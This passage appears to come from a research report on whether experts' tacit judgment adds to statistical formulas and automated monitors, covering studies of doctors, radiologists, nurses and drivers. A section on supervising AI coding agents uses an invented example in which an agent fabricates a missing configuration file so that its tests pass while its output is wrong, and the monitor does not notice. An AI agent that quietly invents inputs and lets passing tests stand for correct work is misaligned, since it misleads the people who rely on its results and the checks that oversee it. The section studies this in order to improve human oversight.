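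Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, though in many others the two were about equally accurate. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl had put the experts' share at no more than 5%. According to *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture notes, formulas kept their advantage when clinicians also had impressions from an interview.

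Experts do better at medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that prediction rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. No rule in any comparison both missed fewer cases and cleared more people than doctors did. The difference may arise because a doctor judges something already present and often learns the answer soon, while a forecast about parole can take years to check.

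### Broken legs

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that group statistics can't settle an individual case. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, each one is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, but in practice nobody knows all the causes.

He allowed one important exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks, and the nurse who saw a patient's eyes fluttering may have noticed one.

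People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the formula. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, quotes a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". The Minnesota notes also report that clinicians who may override the formula do worse than the formula alone.

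It is hard to improve an accurate formula's forecasts by overriding them. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right 80% of the time. An expert who reverses ten of them at random will, on average, correct two errors and introduce eight. To break even, the expert has to find cases where the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the formula is right 95% of the time, the expert has to find cases where it is wrong ten times as often as usual.

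This assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. An expert who only adds to a monitor's warnings can be wrong much more often and still be useful if a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm.

### How the test works

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example in which accuracy is a misleading test of expertise. An outcome depends on X, U and some noise. The algorithm has only X and uses it precisely. The expert sees both X and U, but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, even though the expert has information about U that is unavailable to the algorithm. A second expert might respond just as crudely to X and know nothing about U. Both experts would be less accurate than the algorithm, so comparing each with it on accuracy would not show that only the first is worth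 consulting.

The test's null hypothesis is that the expert is of the second kind. In symbols, Y ⟂ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's prediction and X is the set of recorded features. It means that once we know the recorded features, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
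2. Compute the expert's loss on the real data, for example the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the features and outcomes alone. Compute the loss on this new dataset.
4. Repeat the third step K times.
5. Count the swapped datasets whose loss is no greater than the real one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c) / (K + 1).

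Suppose K is 999 and nine of the swapped datasets have a loss no higher than the real dataset's. The p-value is then (1 + 9) / 1,000, or 0.01. An expert with no extra information would do this well about once in a hundred tries.

To see why this works, take two cases with the same features x. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of their outcomes and predictions, given x, is P(y₁|x) × P(ŷ₁|x) × P(y₂|x) × P(ŷ₂|x). Swapping ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ only reorders the factors, so the swapped arrangement was as likely as the real one. The real dataset is then one more random shuffle, and its loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, with a 1% chance of falling in the lowest ten. If the expert does know something extra, their predictions tend to match the right member of each pair, so swapping them tends to increase the loss.

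A pair of patients provides evidence only if the doctor's decisions differed and so did the outcomes, which rules out most pairs. Suppose a doctor admits one of two apparently identical patients, who then needs an urgent procedure, and discharges the other, who recovers. The doctor made no errors, and swapping the two decisions would create two. If the doctor had admitted both patients, or if both had recovered, swapping the decisions would leave the number of errors unchanged.

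### Emergency decisions about bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps with this by combining nine features, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and fainting, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back to be admitted within 30 days.

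| Rule for admitting patients | Admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Alur and colleagues call the score arguably more accurate than the doctors. Whether it is depends on how bad it is to send home someone who needs treatment. The rule that matched the doctors' 99% sensitivity was slightly less specific than the doctors. The other rules made more correct decisions overall but missed more patients in danger.

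The doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine features, 44 pairs were informative, and the doctors ordered 42 of them correctly (p < 0.001). No algorithm restricted to those nine features could have told the patients in a pair apart.

With only 100 pairs, the evidence was much weaker, at five against one. Alur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.061 because their version of the test breaks ties at random. Counting every tie against the expert, as in the formula above, would give about 0.11.

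The doctors' extra information was not necessarily tacit. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. An algorithm could use the answer too if the hospital recorded it. So the test shows only that the expert knows something missing from the recorded features.

X can also be a model's prediction instead of the raw features. The test then checks whether the expert adds anything to that particular model, which is more practical for anyone who already runs a monitor. But an expert could then pass just by making better use of the same data than the model does.

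### What can go wrong with the test

If two patients in a pair differ slightly, the doctor may be responding to the recorded difference, and the test could falsely indicate hidden knowledge. Alur and colleagues prove that poor matching raises the chance of a false positive by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε measures how far the worst pair departs from a fair coin toss. With 100 pairs, this limit is about 10 percentage points if ε is 0.001, but 63 points if ε is 0.01, which is too high to be reassuring. The bleeding study avoided this problem because its nine coarse features produced many exact matches. The problem would be much harder to avoid with hundreds of features.

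Researchers may see outcomes for only some decisions, just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. The bleeding study had records for both admitted and discharged patients, but the decision could still affect the outcome, as it could with nurses' worry. A specialist might treat an admitted patient whose bleeding would have stopped unaided at home, which would make the doctors seem better informed than they were. Counting readmissions only for discharged patients has the opposite effect. Alur and colleagues point out that the specialists who chose the treatment were not the doctors who admitted the patients, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

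Expert judgment can show a statistical link to outcomes with a tiny p-value and still barely improve the forecast. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same patients, sorted them into seven groups within which simple decision trees could find no useful differences. The doctors' decisions still tracked the outcomes inside these groups. But adding those decisions to the forecast reduced its mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 held-out patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

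The follow-up also describes a policy that automates 86% of the decisions and leaves one group to the doctors. Among patients who didn't need admission, it reduced the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%, with a sensitivity of 97.4%. But admitting everyone with a score above 2, with no doctor involved, did almost as well in the full sample, with a sensitivity of 97% and an unnecessary admission rate of 57%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from being less cautious than the doctors rather than from using what they knew. Both rules also fall short of the 99% sensitivity expected under guidelines.

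### Finding the cases where judgment helps

No two chest X-rays are identical, so the pairing method is little use for them. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead look for groups of cases that no model in a given set can tell apart. Within such a group, each model's predictions have at most a negligible covariance with the outcome, so the two don't rise and fall together. If an expert's predictions do covary with the outcome there, the expert is adding something the models lack. They prove that a simple regression on the expert's prediction will then beat every model in the set. Apart from a small error term, it lowers the mean squared error by at least four times the squared covariance.

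One test used 500 X-rays that eight competition-winning models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists did no better than the models overall. For 148 of the patients, all eight models said the lung was collapsed. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The models' answers could not correlate with the truth within this group because they were all the same, but the radiologists' answers did.

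| Reader | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that radiologists outperformed every model on nearly 30% of patients. That is true by their correlation measure, which gives a score of zero to any model that makes the same prediction for every patient. By the number of correct answers, two radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was behind by nine. The radiologists had real information about who was healthy, but in using it, two of them missed almost as many sick patients as the healthy patients they correctly cleared, and the third missed more.

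The reference answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists who had read the same images, which may make the human readers look better than they were. The three radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so their extra information must have been in the image, and a better model might find it.

Even so, the method found a group of images that a hospital might have overlooked if it sent radiologists only those on which the models disagreed. Radiologists had something to add on these images, although all eight models agreed. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

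A second task gave a similar result. People looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape room and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model, but people's guesses still helped predict the outcome within every group of cases that the model could not separate further. The model used only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A model given the whole photograph might have left people with less to add.

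### When extra information changes nothing

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) raises an objection to such audits, which the first radiologist in the table illustrates. Before the radiologist reads the X-ray, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. A "yes" from the radiologist raises the chance to 79%, and a "no" lowers it to 49%. The answer is informative, but whether it matters for the decision depends on how harmful mistakes would be.

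The patient's chance of having the condition is 49% after the radiologist says "no" and 79% after a "yes", so the reading can change the decision only when the threshold for treatment lies between those figures. If missing a case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to treat anyone whose chance is above one in six, so everyone gets treated whatever the radiologist says. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the threshold is five in six, and no one gets treated.

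Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as the expected loss from keeping the action that looked best before the expert answered, calculated with the probabilities updated on that answer. They prove that its average over the expert's possible answers equals the value of consulting the expert. That value is zero if no answer would change the action, however much the answers improve the forecast.

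They then tested a chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations. When missed cases and false alarms were weighted equally, the readings that most improved the forecast also tended to improve the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. When missed cases were weighted five times as heavily, the correlation was about zero. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily, 18 of the 25 combinations had no decision value. On average, 97% of the cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most sharply also had no decision value.

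This affects which images scarce reviewers should check. With equal costs and enough time to review 10% of the images, choosing those where the radiologist was most likely to change the decision raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing images by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the forecast raised accuracy by only 4.6 points, barely more than the 3.9 from choosing at random. These gains are unusually large because the classifier was poor. Random review of half the images raised accuracy by 20 points, which implies that the classifier alone was wrong at least about 40% of the time.

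The argument is consistent with experts knowing more than the algorithm, but it suggests that when failures are very harmful, their knowledge is most useful for flagging cases the monitor has passed. An expert's suspicion about such a case may justify a check even if it raises a small estimated risk only slightly, whereas an expert's reassurance will rarely be convincing enough to cancel an alarm.

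### What happens when people and AI decide together

Someone still has to combine the expert's judgment with the algorithm's, and people often do this badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

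The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

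The average loss is a warning about systems in which a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, as happened in more than 95% of those studied. That person can reject correct answers, whereas a supervisor who can only add alarms cannot make the monitor miss anything. The average also combines older and newer studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

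Newer evidence mostly supports the original finding. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding outliers. The agents may have made mistakes that the small audits missed, but a separate AI model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors.

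The update also found some evidence that combinations do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. The 2024 review had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed such a division in advance, too few to show an effect. The new result is tentative because the update tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved more problems than the model did alone. GPT-4o solved 71% by itself, which was already better than the average person. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points. The researchers credit people's skill at drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors. Both models are far weaker than the best available in late 2026, and people may find fewer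 errors to correct in a stronger model's answers.

The overlap between the person's mistakes and the AI's also matters. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use strategies that guarantee an improvement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an AI can become more accurate just by getting better at what the expert already knows, which does little for the pair. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people improved more when they worked with a model that had more of the information they lacked.

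## Methods for drawing out tacit cues

The study of bleeding patients showed that emergency doctors knew something their score left out, but the study did not identify what that was. A hospital would have to identify the missing information before it could record it or teach it to new doctors. Simply asking the doctors for their rules often works badly.

### Why experts can't just list their rules

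Experts who are asked for their rules tend to give the ones they were taught, because those are already in words, and leave out what has become automatic. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the U.S. Army, say that direct questions produce little because much of what experts know has become routine. They also warn against making experts answer in an unfamiliar format. A diagnostician who has never used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a breakdown to its possible causes, may fill one in and misrepresent how they diagnose.

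People also invent reasons without realising it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

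The stockings are an extreme case because they did not differ, so any reason based on quality had to be wrong. A fire officer explaining an evacuation may well be naming a real cue, but can't easily tell whether the explanation is a memory or a plausible guess. Klein and MacGregor note that "why" questions in particular encourage people to elaborate on their reasoning in ways that don't match what they were thinking. It is safer to ask what the expert saw and check separately whether it mattered.

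### The critical decision method

Klein's team developed the critical decision method from its interviews with fire officers. Routine cases reveal little because the knowledge is automatic, and completely unfamiliar cases show how someone reasons but not what they know about their work. The interviewer therefore asks about a difficult case that went well only because the expert was experienced. Klein and MacGregor describe a procedure with roughly four steps:

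1. **Choose a hard incident.** The interviewer looks for a case from about the last three months in which a less experienced person might have failed. Errors are useful too. The expert tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible, which helps them see the interviewer as a listener and not an interrogator.
2. **Build a timeline.** The two of them put the events in order, with how long each took and what the expert could see or know at the time. They often draw a map as well. Going through the incident again exposes contradictions and can bring back details, much as it does when investigators interview eyewitnesses.
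3. **Probe each turning point.** The interviewer stops wherever the expert's understanding changed or a different action was possible. They ask what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve, and whether an earlier case came to mind. In one fire, the colour of the smoke turned out to be a cue to the heat.
4. **Ask what a novice would have missed.** The interviewer asks what someone with less experience might have thought or done. They may also ask what would have happened if the expert hadn't acted. That question worked well with wildland firefighters, because the answers revealed what they had been expecting.

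Interviewers adapt their questions to the job. Those studying how paramedics recognise heart attacks asked a lot about what the paramedics saw. Those studying computer specialists skipped such questions and asked how the specialists told one type of problem from another.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on memory. Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year or more, partly because they had thought and talked about them since. But retelling can change a story, and it may have changed the captain's account of the burning floor. The method also would not have corrected Michael Riley's belief that the missile had accelerated. It can produce a good list of possible cues, but the expert's word is not enough to show that any of them predicts anything.

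### What neonatal nurses noticed

The method's best-known use outside firefighting was with nurses who care for premature babies. These babies can die of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, and the early signs are subtle. For *Critical decision method* (1993), Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses first described incidents in their own way, leaving out many signs or describing them only vaguely, and the interviewers' questions then brought these out. Of the 70 cues the nurses had used, 25 were not in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

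The interviews uncovered knowledge that a new nurse could not have looked up, but some of the 25 cues may not be valid. The nurses mostly described babies who turned out to be ill, and a sign may be missing from the literature because it is also common in healthy babies.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) partly dealt with this problem by changing the questions. The study concerned necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel infection that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. Each nurse described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewer then asked for a case in which they had suspected it wrongly, and one in which they had missed it or attributed its signs to something else.

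Militello split the accounts wherever the nurse's view of the baby changed, then recorded the cues and the nurse's level of concern in each of the 117 resulting assessments. At the lowest level of concern, nurses mentioned a swelling abdomen in 29% of assessments and fluid drawn back from the stomach in 25%. Pauses in breathing or a slowing heart were not among the common cues at that level, but nurses mentioned them in 35% of assessments at the second level and 58% at the third. Two coders agreed well on the cues and the level of concern, with a kappa of about 0.81 for each (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but much less well on what the nurses had done (0.50).

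Textbooks already listed the common signs, but often did not say which came early. The nurses supplied the order and the combinations:

- One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling abdomen, made them look for more.
- Two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually made them tell a doctor or charge nurse, so that feeding could stop.
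- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant that the baby needed attention immediately.

A new nurse could follow these rules, so at least some of what the experienced nurses knew could be put into words. But the value of the rules is unknown. Militello points out that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, and the study didn't count how often the same combinations appeared in babies who stayed well. Asking for one wrong hunch shows what false alarms look like but not how common they are.

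The study also compared 14 expert nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, with five who averaged two. To Militello's surprise, the two groups used much the same strategies. Two years may be long enough to learn them, or the experts may have had an advantage that the interviews did not bring out. Five less experienced nurses are too few to tell.

Such studies are slow because each interview took up to two hours and someone then had to code the transcript. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found only eight separate nursing studies that had used the method. Militello (2026), an overview of more than 30 years of research, describes a simpler set of interview methods published in 1998 for people with no training in cognitive psychology.

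### A warning sign in the heartbeat

Interviews can only find cues that people have noticed in some way. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested a warning of sepsis based on a pattern that staff could not reliably see. In the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, a premature baby's heart rate often varies less than usual and slows briefly from time to time. Nurses do notice a slowing heart, as the bowel disease study shows, but no one at the cot can measure how much the gaps between thousands of heartbeats vary.

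The monitor combined the standard deviation of those gaps with measures of their asymmetry and irregularity, and converted the result into the baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours. A reading of 1 meant the average risk, which was 0.62%, so a reading of 4 meant four times that, or still only about 2.5%. Staff saw the current value and a graph of the last five days.

Moorman and colleagues randomised 3,003 babies in nine American hospitals, all of whom weighed under 1,500 grams at birth. All the babies had the usual bedside monitors, and a computer calculated a risk score for each, but staff could see the scores for only half. Staff had been told that they should examine a baby and consider blood tests if its score rose, but the trial didn't require any particular response.

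| Outcome | Score displayed | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Died, among babies under 1,000 grams | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Died within 30 days of a first confirmed sepsis | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The difference in deaths is equivalent to one life saved for every 48 babies monitored, or one for every 23 among the smallest babies. The burden of false alarms seems to have been low, with about 10% more blood cultures and no significant increase in antibiotic use.

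The evidence for the benefit is weaker than those figures suggest. The trial's main outcome was days alive and off a ventilator, which did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08). Mortality was one of four secondary outcomes, and its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for all four tests. Two of the researchers, including Moorman, owned shares in the company that supplied the monitor. But mortality is hard to misreport, and the lower death rate after confirmed sepsis is what we would expect if staff had started treatment sooner. Moorman and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody knows exactly when an infection begins.

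The trial measured what a machine added to experts, the reverse of this report's usual question. Neonatal nurses also watched the babies whose scores were hidden, so if the benefit is real, those nurses were missing some illness or recognising it too late. Staff were still needed to examine the babies and prescribe antibiotics, which the machine could not do. A hospital could use heartbeat statistics alongside the cues nurses notice, but nobody would have found those statistics by listing the nurses' cues.

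### What other methods capture

| Method | What it can capture | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud commentary | What a person considers, and in what order | Judgments that have become automatic |
| Stopping a recording and asking what happens next | Whether a person foresees the event, and how early | Which cue the person used |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, and for how long | What they made of it, and anything they heard |
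| Concern rating | That an expert is worried, at little cost | The reason for the worry |
| Premortem | Ways a plan could fail that nobody has mentioned | Signs of trouble in work already under way |

**Think-aloud commentary** doesn't rely on memory, and in the comparison published in 2000 it generally revealed more than later explanations. But Klein and MacGregor point out that it works better on unfamiliar tasks, where people must reason deliberately. It is therefore least informative about the fast recognition that makes experts worth studying. Putting a judgment into words can also distort it.

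**Stopping a recording** gives answers that a researcher can mark as right or wrong, as in the hazard prediction tests for drivers. It can also identify cues without relying on the expert's explanation. Klein and MacGregor describe a related technique in which an expert reads a case with one piece of information removed and must supply it. A researcher can also change one cue at a time and see whether the expert's judgment changes. Riley, for example, could have watched radar recordings in which the blip first appeared at different distances from the coast. If he had worried more about blips that appeared farther out, that would have supported Ellis's explanation over his own.

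If the expert judges enough cases, a regression can estimate how much weight they give each cue. The resulting formula may predict the expert's judgments well, but it may not describe how they reach them.

**Eye tracking** has found fewer clear differences between experts and novices than one might expect. Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, reviewed 18 studies of drivers and combined the results of 13. Novices (drivers with up to three years' experience) scanned less widely from side to side than experienced drivers. The groups did not differ overall in how long each look lasted, how many looks they took, or how far up and down the scene they searched. Robbins and Chapman conclude that new drivers should learn to scan more widely, but not necessarily to look further down the road.

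Eye tracking is useful for training, but it only identifies where experienced drivers find their cues. Two drivers can look at the same pedestrian while only one sees that she is about to cross. People can also notice things at the edge of their vision. Eye tracking is therefore more useful for choosing what to ask an expert about than for replacing the questions.

**Concern ratings** take the least effort to collect, and the hospital studies provide the best evidence that they contain useful information. A single number like the Mayo Clinic's worry rating can trigger an alarm, but designers can't use it to decide what a monitor should detect, whereas the nine Dutch indicators also record what worried the nurse.

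In a **premortem**, which Klein devised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts about a plan that colleagues support. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when it was only possible. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that students who held a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in other ways. Neither result shows that the reasons people give are the ones that later cause failures. When there are no failures to study yet, a premortem could still help people decide what a monitor should watch.

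### An illustrative protocol for AI agent logs

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, and leaves a log of what it did. The log makes elicitation easier than it was with fire officers, because reviewers don't have to remember what happened. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes an earlier use of the critical decision method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex computer systems.

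*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is the closest recent study of people who supervise agents. It is based on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents daily, about how they oversee the agents. Some developers planned the work with the agent or set limits before it started. Others watched it run or reviewed the result. The interviews also brought out the developers' rules of thumb, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

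That rule shows why elicited cues need checking. Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves cite research on agent-written code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Their study was exploratory, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The researchers aimed to describe how developers oversee agents and what makes that difficult, not to find the signs that come before a failure and measure how well they predict it.

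A study with that aim could work as follows. This protocol is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A company selects 40 finished runs of a coding agent, 20 that failed and 20 that succeeded on similar tasks. Engineers who won't serve as reviewers inspect the finished work to decide which runs failed. The sample includes failures that the automated monitor missed and successes that worried someone at the time.

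**Choosing the stopping points.** For each failed run, an engineer finds the first step where the error is obvious and cuts the log at two points, ten steps and three steps before it. The engineer cuts the logs of successful runs at similar points, so that no one can tell from a log's length whether the run failed.

In one run, the agent is fixing a bug in a billing program. At step 9 it can't find a configuration file, and at step 10 it writes a new one with plausible values. All the tests pass at step 14. At step 20 a trial invoice shows the wrong tax. The first cut comes after step 10. By then the monitor, which looks for failed tests and deleted files, has raised no alert.

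**Asking the questions.** The reviewer reads the log up to the cut and answers in this order:

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| How likely is this run to fail, from 0 to 100? | Gets a judgment before the reviewer has to justify it |
| What will the agent do next? | Gives an answer to compare with the real log |
| Which lines did you notice? | Produces possible cues without asking "why" |
| What should you have seen by now if the run were going well? | Brings out missing steps |
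| What would a new reviewer make of this? | Separates experience from common knowledge |

For the billing run, a reviewer might put the risk at 70 and mark the line where the agent created the file. They might answer the fourth question by saying that the agent should have searched for the original file or asked the user for it. Reviewers aren't told how any run ended until they have reviewed all of them.

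**Scoring the answers.** The researchers calculate the AUC of the reviewers' risk ratings at each cut. They also count the failures that reviewers caught and the monitor missed, along with the extra false alarms. Then they do the same for each cue. Suppose the agent had replaced a missing file with an invented one in 12 of the 20 failed runs and three of the 20 successful ones. This cue would be less reliable in normal use, where perhaps 5% of runs fail, rather than half as in this sample. In 1,000 ordinary runs, it would flag 30 of the 50 failures and about 142 of the 950 successes, so only about one warning in six would be right. If the monitor had already caught nine of the 12 failures that showed the cue, the cue would add only three. The estimates are also rough with so few runs, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to 81%.

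**Checking that the cue is real.** The researchers edit some of the logs so that the agent finds the original file, then show the edited logs to new reviewers. If the new reviewers are just as worried as those who read the unedited logs, the invented file probably didn't cause the concern. Any cue that passes this check still needs testing on new runs, because with dozens of possible cues and only 40 runs, a few will separate failures from successes by chance.

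## Building expert cues into monitoring systems

An automated monitor can't use a cue that an expert has named until someone builds it in. Designers can write down what experts say, fit a model to their judgments, or track what they do. Each approach loses a different part of the expertise, and only some of the resulting monitors can run without the expert.

### What experts say

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules collected from specialists. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed one of the best known, MYCIN, to advise on treating serious infections. Under one of its several hundred rules, MYCIN treated a bloodstream infection as fairly strong evidence for *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria, if the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut.

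In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to assess treatment recommendations for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who or what had made each one. The specialists found recommendations from the computer program MYCIN acceptable in 65% of their assessments. The figure for Stanford's own infectious disease experts ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

Written rules could therefore match experts on a narrow problem. Getting the rules was the hard part, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called it the bottleneck. Programmers had to interview a specialist, run the program on real cases, and go back to the specialist whenever an answer looked wrong. The rules also went out of date. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included every necessary part. XCON grew to thousands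 of rules, and the company had to rewrite many of them every year as its products changed.

Experts also leave out cues they use without noticing, but an incomplete list can still be useful. Adding the Dutch nurses' nine indicators to a vital-sign score improved it, and a programmer could easily turn the neonatal nurses' rules for suspected bowel disease into an alert.

Experts can now annotate examples from which a model learns the general pattern. Liu and colleagues did this with the 523 driving scenarios they had collected. Their system, PR-Reasoner, first posted in 2025, trains vision-language models to connect a visible precursor to a hazard that is not yet visible. The model receives five frames from two seconds of driving, all from before the hazard appears. It must then describe the scene, name the precursor, infer the hidden hazard, suggest a response and choose a driving command.

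In one scene, a black SUV brakes ahead on a highway. Before training, one of the models reported nothing unusual and chose to keep its speed. After training, it took the brake lights as a sign of a hidden obstacle and chose to slow down.

For each scenario, two experts agreed on the precursor, the hazard and the causal link between them. Three AI models then drafted, checked and merged the longer explanations used for training. Experts audited 10% of these explanations, and 3.8% of that sample needed redoing. The experts therefore supplied the link from cue to hazard, which is the difficult part, without having to write a rule for every situation.

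Liu and colleagues trained seven open models of one to eight billion parameters and tested them on the 15% of scenarios they held back. The table shows their average results across the seven models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| What the score measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Identifying the hidden hazard | 0.28 | 0.38 |
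| Avoiding unsupported claims about risk | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Choosing a suitable action | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The models got much better at choosing an action but only a little better at identifying the danger. This is probably because every scenario in the test contains a real hazard, so a model that had only learned to recommend slowing down would still get a good action score. Testing whether the models foresee hazards or are just cautious would require similar clips in which the car ahead brakes for an ordinary reason, such as a red light. An AI model from the same family as three of the seven tested scored the answers, which may have favoured those written in a familiar style.

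The gains depended on training, not just on telling the models what to look for. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained eight-billion-parameter model to find a precursor first, its hazard score rose only from 0.34 to 0.36, and it made more unsupported claims. Training it on each step separately, as well as on complete answers, raised its score for avoiding such claims from 0.10 to 0.26, which is still low. In about 81% of the poor answers the researchers inspected from this model, it had confused which road user was where or what they were doing. Such errors limit the value of expert cues, because knowing what braking means helps little if the model has misidentified which car is braking.

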